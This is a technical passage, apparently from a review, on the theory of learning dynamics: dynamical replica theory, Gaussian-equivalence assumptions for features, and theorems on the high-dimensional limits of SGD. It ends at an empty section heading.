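Dynamical replica theory uses replicas to follow training itself. Coolen and Saad applied it to perceptrons in 1998 and developed it in two papers the next year. The first, *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I. General Theory* (Coolen and Saad, 1999), uses three observables: the student's squared length, its overlap with the teacher, and the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of the student's field $x$ and the teacher's field $y$ on the training examples. Because $P(x,y)$ is a function, it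 counts as infinitely many order parameters.

Suppose that an update on an example with fields $x$ and $y$ changes the student's field on that example by $\eta_0G(x,y)$. With time measured in updates per input, the distribution obeys

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{\partial P(x,y)}{\partial t}={}&\frac1\delta\Big[\int dx'\,P(x',y)\,\delta\big(x-x'-\eta_0G(x',y)\big)-P(x,y)\Big]\\&-\eta_0\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\int dx'dy'\,\mathcal A(x,y;x',y')\,G(x',y')+\frac{\eta_0^2}{2}\langle G^2\rangle\frac{\partial^2P(x,y)}{\partial x^2}.\end{aligned}$$

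(The $\delta$ with an argument is the delta function.) The first line describes examples whose fields jump when SGD draws them again. The second describes how each update changes the fields of all the other examples, with a systematic part and a random part. The 1998 derivation expanded all the observables to second order in the weight change. This is not enough for $P(x,y)$ because the field on the example in use changes by a finite amount, so the 1999 version keeps the full jump.

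The equation is exact for large $N$ but does not close, because the function $\mathcal A$ depends on the inner products between training inputs with given fields, and these depend on the full distribution of the weights at that moment. Coolen and Saad close it by assuming that the three observables obey closed equations and that these equations are the same for nearly all training sets. If the first assumption holds, the details of the weight distribution cannot matter, so they replace it with the simplest one, in which all weight vectors with the current values of the observables are equally likely.

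Calculating $\mathcal A$ then requires averaging a ratio over training sets, because the normalisation of the uniform distribution depends on the data. A version of the replica identity replaces the reciprocal of the normalisation with the normalisation to the power $n-1$, in the limit $n\to0$, which introduces $n$ copies of the student. With replica symmetry, this gives a saddle-point problem for one overlap and one unknown function, which must be solved again at each time step.

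The theory is exact if the observables obey closed equations. It is also exact in equilibrium if the objective depends only on the chosen observables and the dynamics satisfies detailed balance, meaning that every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Langevin training on ridge regression meets these conditions. Away from equilibrium, the uniform distribution is usually an approximation.

Gradient flow in linear regression shows what the theory leaves out. Suppose the target weights are zero, the labels have no noise, and the starting weights are random with unit variance. After time $t$, the squared error along an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The uniform distribution instead gives $1/(a+b\lambda)$, where $a$ and $b$ are chosen to match the current squared length and training loss. The two agree closely at first. At $\delta=1$, the theory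 gives the correct first and second derivatives of the training loss at $t=0$, but a third derivative of $-120$ instead of the exact $-112$.

### Tests on learning rules

In the second paper, *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets II. Tests and Applications*, Coolen and Saad (1999) compared the theory with exact results for the Hebb rule, whose updates never depend on the student's weights. When each update averages over the whole training set, the theory is exact for all the observables at all times. They note that the student's length and overlap were not a hard test, because calculating them for the Hebb rule requires no replicas. The training error was a harder test, because it depends on the non-Gaussian distribution of the fields.

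For Hebbian learning from one example at a time, the theory provably gives exactly the test error at all times, the mean student field for each teacher field, and the final state. With one training example per input dimension, the final error rates are about 29% on new examples and 7% on the training set. No exact solution was found for the full distribution at intermediate times, but an approximate solution matched simulations with 10,000 input dimensions.

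The perceptron and AdaTron rules have no exact solution of this kind. At $\delta=1$, the full theory's predictions for training and test errors differed from simulations by about as much as finite-size effects would explain. The predicted field distributions also agreed well with simulations, except near zero, where AdaTron learning produces a sharp jump that the numerical grid was too coarse to resolve.

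The full equations took a lot of computation to solve, so Coolen and Saad tried three simplifications. The first sets $n=1$ instead of $n=0$ in part of the saddle-point problem, and its curves almost matched those of the full theory. The second expands for large training sets and avoids the saddle-point problem. It underestimated the gap between training and test error but worked surprisingly well even at $\delta=0.5$. The third assumes a Gaussian shape for part of the solution. It worked well for the Hebb rule but poorly for the others, because it put too many training examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

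### Comparison with the exact solution

The generating-functional solution of Heimel and Coolen needs no closure hypothesis. It keeps correlation and response functions at pairs of times, so it retains the memory that is lost by assuming a uniform distribution.

Dynamical replica theory uses only the present values of its observables, but it requires solving for an unknown function at every step. The exact theory avoids this but requires storing the whole history. Heimel and Coolen solved the exact theory's equations by simulating 20,000 typical examples with correlated noise. Both theories agreed well with simulations of the perceptron and AdaTron rules, which suggests that the closure error is small in those cases. This agreement does not show that the closure is exact, and the tests cover only a limited range of times and learning rates.

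The exact equations can also describe final states that have no Gibbs distribution. Online perceptron learning need not follow the gradient of any objective, so equilibrium methods do not apply to it directly. Heimel and Coolen added weight decay, assumed that the correlations eventually depend only on time differences and that the total response is finite, and reduced the final state to four numbers: the student's squared length, its overlap with the teacher, the correlation that persists at long times, and the total response. This reduction uses a simplification known to work for systems with detailed balance, but they could not prove it for online learning. Still, the resulting predictions for the Hebb and perceptron rules agreed almost perfectly with single runs of 6,000 inputs.

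## Replacing real features with Gaussian ones

Nearly every formula so far assumes that the features are either Gaussian or independent of one another. Image features and place cells are neither. To apply the formulas to them, we measure the means and covariances of the real features and calculate the learning curve for Gaussian features with the same means and covariances. Gaussian equivalence is the assumption that the real features have the same learning curve. Bordelon and colleagues make this assumption for TD learning and test it in simulations, but do not try to prove it.

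The premise can mean that the loss averaged over many runs agrees with the Gaussian theory, that the loss in a single run agrees, or that the whole distribution of the weights agrees. For an extreme kind of feature, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

### Average curves, single runs and weight distributions

Suppose each example activates only one of the $N$ features, chosen at random, and the active feature equals $\sqrt N$ or $-\sqrt N$ with equal probability. (Without the random sign, this is a lookup table with one weight per state.) These features have mean zero and covariance $I$, like independent standard Gaussians.

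If feature $i$ occurs $c$ times in a batch, the gradient step multiplies the error of weight $i$ by $1-\eta c/\alpha$. For large $N$, $c$ is a Poisson variable with mean $\alpha$, so the average of the squared multiplier is $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/\alpha$. Gaussian features give the same factor, so the average curves agree for any initial weights.

Now let $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$. In one step, about 90.5% of the weight errors stay the same, 9% halve, and nearly all the rest become zero. If the initial error is spread evenly over many weights, the loss after this step is close to 0.9275 of its starting value in every run, so single runs also agree with the Gaussian theory. However, the distribution of weight errors differs from the theory's prediction. If every weight error starts at 1, the theory predicts a bell curve with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.16. The actual errors have the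 same mean and standard deviation, but nearly all of them equal 1, 0.5 or 0.

If all the initial error is in one weight, individual runs differ too. With Gaussian features, the loss would still fall to about 0.9275 of its starting value in nearly every run of a large model. With these features, the average over runs is also 0.9275, but the loss doesn't change in 90% of runs and falls to a quarter of its starting value in 9%.

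### Fourth moments and the average curve

The average curves agree for a reason specific to the squared loss. Each update multiplies the weight error by a matrix that is quadratic in the features, and the loss is quadratic in the weight error, so one step brings in products of at most four features. Since every batch is new, the average curve depends on the feature distribution only through its second and fourth moments, as Bordelon and Pehlevan showed for regression. Two kinds of features that share these moments therefore have exactly the same average curve at any $N$ and $B$.

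The average step involves only second moments. Fourth moments enter through the sampling noise, so their effect shrinks as the batch grows. In TD learning, the fourth moments involve products of features at different times in an episode. Bordelon and colleagues give the exact equations but call them "especially cumbersome". With 300 features, there are 8.1 billion products of four features for each choice of times, although many are equal by symmetry. For Gaussian features, the means and covariances determine all these moments.

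We can calculate the correction when the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The direct calculation for isotropic Gaussian features required the average of $(e\cdot\psi)^2|\psi|^2$, which was $(N+2)|e|^2$. Let $\kappa=\langle\psi_i^4\rangle-3$ be the excess fourth moment, which is zero for a Gaussian variable. Each squared component $e_i^2$ now appears with $\langle\psi_i^4\rangle=3+\kappa$ from its own feature and 1 from each of the other $N-1$. The average becomes $(N+2+\kappa)|e|^2$, and each step multiplies the average loss by

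$$(1-\eta)^2+\frac{\eta^2(N+1+\kappa)}{B}.$$

This formula, which Bordelon and colleagues also give, is exact for any $N$ and $B$. The effect of a fixed $\kappa$ disappears as $N$ grows.

For example, we can compare Gaussian features with features that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, for which $\kappa=-2$. The following losses are fractions of the initial loss, again with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$.

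| Features, $N$ | Batch size, $B$ | Factor, Gaussian | Factor, $\pm1$ | Loss after 100 steps, Gaussian | Loss after 100 steps, $\pm1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9300 | 0.9250 | 0.00071 | 0.00041 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.92753 | 0.92748 | 0.000540 | 0.000537 |

With ten features, a difference of half a percentage point per step grows to a factor of 1.7 after 100 steps. Learning is faster with the $\pm1$ features because every feature vector has a squared length of exactly $N$. Gaussian vectors vary in length, and the extra noise from longer ones outweighs the reduction from shorter ones. With 1,000 features, the losses differ by only 0.5%. Bordelon and colleagues also found that the gap between simulations and the Gaussian theory shrank as they added features, in TD learning with non-Gaussian power-law features and batches of five episodes.

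However, $\kappa$ can grow with $N$. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability $k/N$, so that each example has $k$ active features on average. The features might record, for example, which of many rare words occur in a short text. If active features have random signs and each feature is scaled to variance 1, then $\kappa=N/k-3$, and for large $N$ the noise term is $1+1/k$ times its Gaussian value. When $k=1$, the noise term is twice its Gaussian value, and increasing $N$ with $k$ fixed does not reduce it.

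Features can also have tails so heavy that the fourth moment is infinite even though the covariance is finite, as in Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. The average loss is then infinite after a single step. Most runs can still stay close to the Gaussian curve, because the infinite average comes from rare runs with enormous updates.

### A shared scale

A large number of features is no help if they all vary together. Multiply each Gaussian example by its own random scale $s$, with $\langle s^2\rangle=1$. Photographs that differ in contrast have a shared scale of this kind. The features are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is the isotropic one. But the average of $(e\cdot\psi)^2|\psi|^2$ is now $\langle s^4\rangle(N+2)|e|^2$, and for large $N$ the loss factor is

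$$(1-\eta)^2+\frac{\eta^2\langle s^4\rangle}{\alpha}.$$

If $s^2$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, then $\langle s^4\rangle=1.25$, so the noise term is 25% larger than the Gaussian theory predicts at any model size. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the loss after 100 steps is about twice the prediction. The largest stable step size falls from 0.182 to 0.148.

Looking at one feature at a time would not reveal this. Each feature has $\kappa=0.75$, which would be negligible if the features were independent, but their squares are correlated. For two different features, $\langle\psi_i^2\psi_j^2\rangle$ is 1.25 instead of 1, and with $N$ features there are about $N^2$ such pairs. The Gaussian theory therefore needs weak dependence between features as well as a large number of them. A quick check is to compare the average of $|\psi|^4$ in the data with its value for mean-zero Gaussian features,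 $(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma)^2+2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^2$.

Quadratic features are an intermediate case. Suppose the inputs are $D$ independent standard Gaussians, and the features are all the products $x_ix_j$ of different inputs and the shifted squares $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$. These $N=D(D+1)/2$ features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but they all tend to be large when $|x|^2$ is large. When we average over directions of the weight error, the $N+2$ in the Gaussian calculation becomes $(D^2+9D+16)/2+4/(D+1)$. With 50 inputs, there are 1,275 features and the noise is about 16% larger than for Gaussian features. For large $D$, the excess is about $8/D$, so reducing it to 2% takes about 400 inputs and 80,000 features.

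Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a bound that covers many dependent features. Suppose that for some number $a$ and every symmetric matrix $G$ without negative eigenvalues,

$$\langle\psi\psi^\top G\,\psi\psi^\top\rangle\;\le\;(a+1)\,\Sigma G\Sigma+a\,\Sigma\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma G),$$

where the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The average loss is then at most the Gaussian prediction for a batch of size $B/a$. For Gaussian features, $a=1$. For the two-scale example, the bound holds with $a=1.375$, while the exact result corresponds to dividing the batch size by 1.25.

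### Tests on images and grids

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the fourth moments of the random ReLU features of images described earlier with their Gaussian values. For the 20 directions of largest variance, they measured the average of $\phi_i\phi_j|\psi|^2$, where $\phi_i$ is the component of the features along eigenvector $i$ of $\Sigma$. A strong shared scale would show up in this average. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the differences from the Gaussian theory were only about 5% of the size of the entries.

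A 5% error in the noise can still matter in a long run. In the isotropic example with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, it would change the loss after 100 steps by about 14%. The error matters less for power-law features when sampling noise adds only a few per cent to the loss, because the Gaussian assumption affects only that addition.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also applied the Gaussian approximation to a fixed training set of MNIST images. If SGD draws examples from the set with replacement, each draw is an independent sample from a distribution over the $P$ training points. The exact average curve again depends only on second and fourth moments, which are now those of the training set. They replaced the fourth moments with those of a Gaussian with the same covariance, and the resulting equations accurately predicted both training and test loss.

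The TD theory's success with polynomial and Fourier features on the grid is further evidence, because those features are far from independent. Every feature was a fixed function of the agent's two coordinates. For the polynomial features, Bordelon and colleagues raised the coordinates to randomly chosen powers and multiplied the results. The Fourier features were waves across the grid, with less power at higher frequencies.

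Part of the theory's success here does not depend on Gaussian equivalence. The average TD update depends only on the correlations $\Sigma(t,t')$, which the theory takes from the real features, so with very large batches the predicted curve would be right for any feature distribution. Small batches and plateaus are a stronger test of Gaussian equivalence, because sampling noise makes up more of the error there.

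### Theorems for trained models

*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* proves Gaussian equivalence for a class of dependent features. In this paper, Hu and Lu (2020) study features $\psi=g(F^\top x)$, where $x$ has $D$ independent Gaussian inputs, $F$ is a random matrix and the nonlinear function $g$ acts on each component. They compare these with the Gaussian features

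$$\psi_G=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1F^\top x+\mu_2z .$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, independent of $x$. For a standard Gaussian variable $u$, the constants are $\mu_0=\langle g(u)\rangle$, $\mu_1=\langle u\,g(u)\rangle$ and $\mu_2^2=\langle g(u)^2\rangle-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2$. For ReLU, $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The nonlinear part of each feature is a deterministic function of the input, but it has the same effect as independent noise.

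Hu and Lu proved that the two kinds of features lead to the same training error when $D$, $N$ and $P$ grow in proportion. Their proof assumes that the entries of $F$ are independent Gaussians, that the target depends on a single projection of the input, and that the loss is smooth and convex, with a strongly convex penalty on the weights. Their result for the test error also assumes that the training error of a slightly modified Gaussian problem has a well-behaved limit. The proof requires $g$ to be odd, which excludes ReLU, but simulations with ReLU, 200 inputs and 600 training examples agreed closely with the Gaussian predictions.

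This theorem covers the weights that minimise the training objective, so it supports the static predictions of the replica method. It does not cover the path that SGD takes to reach them.

### Theorems for the path of SGD

*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) covers one-pass SGD on inputs from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic data. The paper establishes rigorous conditions for equivalence when the generative model has one layer, and uses the equivalence to derive closed equations for two-layer networks. It supports the equivalence for deep, pre-trained generative models with experiments.

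For single runs, *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* proves that the order parameters follow the same curve for many non-Gaussian inputs as for Gaussian ones. The theorem applies to losses that depend on the data through a few weighted sums, over a number of steps proportional to $N$. The inputs may belong to several classes with different means, but within each class they must be independent, with equal variances and enough finite moments (24 are enough for classification with a logistic loss). The initial weights and the class means or target weights must also be spread over many coordinates, so a weight vector of length 1 can have no entry much larger than $1/\sqrt N$.

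Under this condition, each weighted sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay spread out during training. Without the condition, the result can fail even for independent inputs. The paper's example is phase retrieval, where each answer is the square of a weighted sum. If the inputs are $\pm1$ and all the weight is on one of them, the squared sum is the same for every example, whereas with Gaussian inputs it would vary widely.

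Even when the curves agree, the small fluctuations around them may differ. A weighted sum of non-Gaussian inputs can differ from a Gaussian by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. This usually has no visible effect on the curve, but at a fixed point the predicted drift is zero and the correction is as large as the random fluctuations. The paper proves that the fluctuations can then differ, using the example of a nonlinear student that starts near an unstable fixed point and receives inputs with a nonzero third moment. A student can therefore leave a plateau differently under two kinds of inputs, even if both give the same large-scale equations.

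Nishiyama and Imaizumi consider independent inputs with mean zero, equal variance and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. They prove that the full weight distribution has the same limit for all such inputs, including Gaussian ones, but their theorem concerns the diffusion approximation to multi-pass SGD. Fan and Wang's theorem for SGD itself also allows non-Gaussian inputs. Neither theorem covers the one-active-feature example, because its features are dependent and have rare large values.

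None of these theorems covers TD learning with place cells or polynomial features, so the evidence there is still experimental.

### When Gaussian equivalence fails

A model with enough features and data to learn quadratic functions can have a non-Gaussian output even in the large-system limit. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study random features when $N$ and $P$ both grow in proportion to $D^2$. In one experiment, they compare two targets that lead to the same Gaussian model: a random combination of all quadratic and cubic terms in 50 inputs, and a polynomial of a single projection $u\cdot x$.

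For the random target, the Gaussian theory predicted the test error correctly with every loss tried. For the single-projection target, it was correct only when both training and testing used the squared loss. It failed when training used the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, or when the test error was measured by counting wrong labels.

The difference comes from the shape of the output's distribution. A random quadratic function adds up many small contributions, so its output is nearly Gaussian. The quadratic part of a single-projection target is proportional to $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $z$ is one standard Gaussian variable. This expression has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is negative 68% of the time instead of 50%. The mean squared error of a fitted model depends only on means and covariances, so the difference in shape does not affect it. The difference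 does affect the number of wrong labels, which depends on how often the output has each sign.

Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping the non-Gaussian feature that depends on $u\cdot x$ and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables. They prove that this gives the right training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets. Like Hu and Lu's theorem, their result describes the fitted model, not the path of SGD.

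Data made up of several groups can also need more than an overall mean and covariance. In the shared-scale example, the data with $s^2=0.5$ and $s^2=1.5$ form two Gaussian groups, and keeping them separate gives the right curve, while replacing both with a single Gaussian does not. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024), which concerns mixtures where Gaussian universality fails, describes an earlier universality result for mixtures whose key assumption applies to each group separately.

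Networks that learn their own features have more ways to use the non-Gaussian parts of the data. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) concerns networks that learn higher moments of their inputs as training goes on. Replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones removes the information in those moments, so it can reproduce such a network's behavior only while the network relies on means and covariances.

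## Finite size, step size, time horizon and fixed features

Even with exactly Gaussian features, a single run may not follow the average curve. The loss is a sum of contributions from the eigendirections of $\Sigma$, and it becomes predictable in a large model only if many directions contribute comparable amounts.

### How many directions share the loss

Suppose that the weight errors are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $M$, for example because each run starts from different random weights. The variance of the loss over runs, divided by its squared mean, is then

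$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Sigma M)^2\big]}{(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma M)^2}.$$

If $M=I$ and all the eigenvalues are equal, this ratio is $2/N$, and with 1,000 features the loss varies by about 4.5%. If $\lambda_k=k^{-2}$, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{2\sum_k k^{-4}}{\big(\sum_k k^{-2}\big)^2}=\frac{2\pi^4/90}{(\pi^2/6)^2}=0.8 .$$

The standard deviation of the loss is then about 89% of its mean, whether the model has a hundred features or a million. The first direction carries 61% of the average loss, and adding features with smaller and smaller variance hardly changes that share. Relative to its mean, the loss varies as much as it would if it were spread equally over 2.5 directions.

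For $\lambda_k=k^{-b}$, the ratio goes to zero as $N$ grows if $b\le1$, though at $b=1$ it is still 0.016 with a million features. If $b>1$, it approaches a positive limit, such as 0.027 at $b=1.1$. So a spectrum can fail the condition in principle and still give fairly repeatable runs.

The recursion for the expected loss remains exact in all these cases. Bordelon and Pehlevan treat the loss of one run as a random variable and calculate only its mean.

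Training can make the runs more alike. With $\lambda_k=k^{-2}$, $\eta=0.5$ and very large batches, the ratio falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.04 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 10,000. By then, the remaining error is spread across many low-variance directions.

### Small steps average over examples

A small step size also makes runs agree. In the extreme case, all the error lies along one direction of variance 1, and the variance in other directions is negligible. With one example per step, each update multiplies the error by $1-\eta z^2$, where $z$ is a fresh standard Gaussian. For small $\eta$, the logarithm of the loss changes by about $-2\eta z^2$ per example. After $n=t/\eta$ examples, the total change has mean $-2t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8\eta t}$.

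At $\eta=0.01$ and $t=1$, each run has used 100 examples, and its loss typically differs from the middle of the distribution by about 28%. At $\eta=0.0001$, reaching the same $t$ takes 10,000 examples, and the typical difference is about 3%. The difference shrinks because each run averages over more examples, rather than over more directions.

The sampling noise that the theory describes also disappears. At $\eta=0.01$ and $t=1$, it raises the average loss by only 2%, far less than the scatter between runs. In a model with many comparable directions, the scatter vanishes as $N$ grows, but the noise can still change the average loss substantially. With only a few important directions, small steps make both negligible, and the dynamics reduce to gradient flow.

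Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He (2023) analyse such a case in *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance*. Their features vary smoothly with position, like readings from closely spaced sensors, so a few directions carry most of the variance at any $N$. With $m$ steps per unit of time and a step size proportional to $1/(Nm)$, the weight errors follow a deterministic gradient-flow equation when label noise is low. When sampling of the features is the main source of fluctuations, single runs deviate from the equation's solution by order $1/\sqrt m$. The solution depends on the features only through their covariance, but the size of the deviations also depends on their fourth moments.

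Strong label noise can prevent this averaging. If the noise has a standard deviation of order $N\sqrt m$, about $\sqrt m$ times the typical signal, the weights stay random in the limit. With still stronger noise, the drift towards the target disappears, leaving only random motion.

### Which noise survives

For isotropic features and small steps, each update multiplies the average loss by about $1-2\eta+\eta^2N/B$. Measuring time by $t=\eta n$ gives

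$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-(2-\tau)\,C,\qquad \tau=\frac{\eta N}{B}.$$

This is the same $\tau$ as in training with small batches from a fixed data set, and here too, training is stable only when $\tau<2$. The noise persists as the model grows if $\tau$ approaches a positive number. The losses below are fractions of the initial loss for $N=10{,}000$.

| Batch size $B$ | Step size $\eta$ | $\tau$ | Examples used by $t=3$ | Loss at $t=3$ |
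|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 3,000,000 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3,000,000 | 0.0025 |

A step size of 0.01 is large enough for the noise to matter with batches of 100 but not with batches of 10,000. Whether a step is "small" depends on the number of features $N$ and the batch size $B$. When $B$ is proportional to $N$, the step size $\eta$ can stay fixed, but with smaller batches $\eta$ must shrink as $N$ grows.

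The order of the limits matters for the same reason. If $\eta$ goes to zero first, at fixed $N$ and $B$, then $\tau$ also goes to zero and the noise vanishes, even if $N$ is then taken to infinity. The noise remains if $N$ grows first at fixed $\tau$. The number of examples per feature at time $t$ is $t/\tau$, so taking $\eta$ to zero first amounts to assuming unlimited data for each feature.

*A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN* (Wang, Hu and Lu, 2018) compares the two limits for a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. When the learning rate goes to zero first, each weight follows a deterministic path, with one equation per weight. When the dimension grows first, a few overlaps are deterministic and the individual weights stay random. In this model, too much background noise in the data prevents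 the generator from finding the features of the real data, and too little makes training oscillate.

A larger step can also change which starting points succeed. Ben Arous and colleagues study how SGD recovers a hidden direction from noisy tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices. At the step size where noise still affects learning, a student whose initial overlap with the hidden direction is below a threshold loses that overlap, even if the signal is strong enough for students that start with more overlap to succeed. The threshold goes to zero as the step size shrinks relative to $1/N$.

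In two-layer networks, the number of hidden units is a third quantity that can grow. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) studies these networks under one-pass training. In *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) treat the limits of small learning rate, many inputs and many hidden units in one analysis. They find that in high dimensions, even an infinitely wide student stays close to the few directions that determine the target. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) also treats very wide students, but in a regime where the sampling noise vanishes.

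### Theorems for online learning

Several theorems relate these limits to SGD with one fresh example per step. In the table, $t_{\max}$ is any fixed number of steps per dimension, and $C$ stands for constants whose values the theorems do not give.

| Theorem | Main hypotheses | Guarantee | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian background noise, smooth functions with bounded derivatives, initial weights spread over many coordinates | expected gap at each step at most $C/\sqrt N$ | $Nt_{\max}$ |
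| Goldt and colleagues | isotropic Gaussian inputs, finitely many hidden units, bounded smooth activation | expected gap at each step at most $C/\sqrt N$ | $Nt_{\max}$ |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | finitely many statistics that close, bounds on their derivatives and on the moments of the gradient | the distribution of the whole path converges, with no stated rate | of order 1/step size |
| Collins-Woodfin and colleagues | Gaussian inputs whose largest covariance eigenvalue stays bounded, loss that depends on a few weighted sums | largest gap in the run at most $N^{-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$ | $Nt_{\max}$, while the weights stay bounded |
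| Collins-Woodfin and Paquette | least squares, general covariance, inputs with light tails | largest gap in the run nearly $e^{Cn/N}/\sqrt N$ | $N\ln N/C$ |

*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) covers logistic regression and some nonlinear models as well as least squares. For general covariance, it uses a small set of overlaps for each eigendirection. These sets interact only through their averages, as the squared errors $c_k$ did in linear regression. The probability that the paper's bound fails decreases faster than any power of $1/N$ as $N$ grows.

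Their theorem allows steep spectra such as $\lambda_k=k^{-2}$ without contradicting the example with the ratio of 0.8, because their step size is proportional to $1/N$. With steps this small and a finite total variance, the noise term is proportional to $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma/N$ and vanishes, so the runs agree and the limiting curve is gradient flow.

They also find that the largest step size for which the weights keep approaching the target depends on the average eigenvalue of the covariance. Standard conditions use the largest eigenvalue, which can be much bigger. In noiseless logistic regression with 1,000 features, they compared spectra with different largest eigenvalues but the same average of 1. The threshold was close to $\eta_0=12$ for every spectrum, although the best step size and learning speed varied.

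All these bounds limit the absolute gap between a run and the curve. With a million features, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001, so once the loss is well below 0.001, a bound of this size doesn't guarantee that the prediction is accurate to within, say, 10%.

### How long the prediction lasts

The factor $e^{Cn/N}$ in Collins-Woodfin and Paquette's bound grows quickly. If $C$ were 1, it would cancel the $1/\sqrt N$ after $\frac12\ln N$ examples per feature, or about seven for a million features. The factor grows because the proof lets early discrepancies build up, and the real gap can be much smaller.

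A limited time horizon can be harmless, as in the isotropic linear model. When each step uses a single example and the best step size, the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2t/N}$. With 1,000 features, runs therefore differ by a factor of about $e$ only when $t=500$, when the loss is around $e^{-500}$ of its starting value.

The time horizon matters more when the spectrum is steep. With $\lambda_k=k^{-2}$ and $\eta=0.5$, direction 1,000 needs about a million steps to lose most of its squared error. The best division of computation between steps and weights can also require $n$ to grow as $N^b$, well beyond $N\ln N$. The expected-loss recursion still holds over such long horizons, but the theorems do not guarantee that single runs will agree with it.

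Nonlinear models can spend a long time near an unstable point. Ben Arous and colleagues analyse matrix principal component analysis, where each example is a noisy copy of $s\,vv^\top$ and the student tries to find the unit vector $v$. A random start has an overlap $m$ of about $1/\sqrt N$ with $v$. In the limiting equation, an overlap of zero stays at zero forever. To see how the student escapes, they follow $\tilde m=\sqrt N\,m$, which eventually obeys

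$$d\tilde m=4(s-1)\,\tilde m\,dt+2\sqrt2\;dW ,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps divided by $N$. If $s>1$, $\tilde m$ grows as $e^{4(s-1)t}$, so $m$ becomes of order one at about $t=\ln N/[8(s-1)]$. For $s=1.2$, this is 4.6 for $N=1{,}500$ and 8.9 for $N=1.5$ million. Learning therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $N\ln N$, an estimate that Ben Arous and colleagues expect one could prove. If $s<1$, the drift pulls $\tilde m$ back towards zero, and escape takes far longer.

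A linear model with a stable step size has no such unstable point. Its expected loss falls from any starting point with positive loss, so random initial weights do not add a factor of $\ln N$.

In some nonlinear models, the order parameters are already random at the start. Ben Arous and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the XOR problem, which is to separate four clusters in which opposite corners share a label. When the data have little noise and the initial weights are random, SGD reaches a poor classifier with probability 29/32. The few second-layer weights are order parameters, and their starting values vary from run to run. Once we fix those values, the early path is again predictable. As the second layer becomes wider, the probability of reaching the best possible classifier approaches 1.

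### When a wide network is a linear model

The features of a wide network are the derivatives of its output with respect to the weights at the start of training. A linear theory applies only if these derivatives change very little while the output changes by an amount of order one.

Suppose a network with one input $x$ and $H$ hidden units has output $\frac{x}{\sqrt H}\sum_i a_ib_i$, where all weights are initially standard Gaussian. To change the output by $x$, training only has to change the average of $a_ib_i$ by $1/\sqrt H$. With 10,000 hidden units, weight changes of about 1% are enough, and the derivatives change by similarly small amounts. If we divide the sum by $H$ instead of $\sqrt H$, the average of $a_ib_i$ has to change by 1, so the weights and features change substantially, however wide the network is.

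Diagonal linear networks show the transition in a single equation. Their output is $w\cdot x$ with $w_i=\frac12(u_i^2-v_i^2)$, and training changes $u$ and $v$. If every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at $a$, gradient flow with unlimited data gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\sqrt{w_i^2+a^4}\;(w_i-w_i^*).$$

The square root acts as a learning rate for each weight. For a target of 1 and $a=3$, it rises from 9 to 9.06 during training, so the model is nearly linear. For $a=0.1$, it rises from 0.01 to 1, so learning starts slowly and speeds up, and weights with larger targets are learned first. A weight with target 2 reaches half its target at about $t=3.0$, and one with target 1 does so at about $t=5.3$.

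A network can also leave the linear regime late, so a linear theory can match the early curve perfectly and still miss a later change. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) adds a penalty on $u$ and $v$. For large $a$, the model first behaves like linear regression and fits the data within a time of order $1/a^2$. The penalty gradually shrinks $u$ and $v$, and at a time of about $2\ln(a)$ divided by the penalty strength, the model starts moving to a sparser solution that generalises better. For $a=10$ and a penalty of 0.1, the first stage lasts about 0.01 and the second begins near $t=46$.

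### Order parameters when features move

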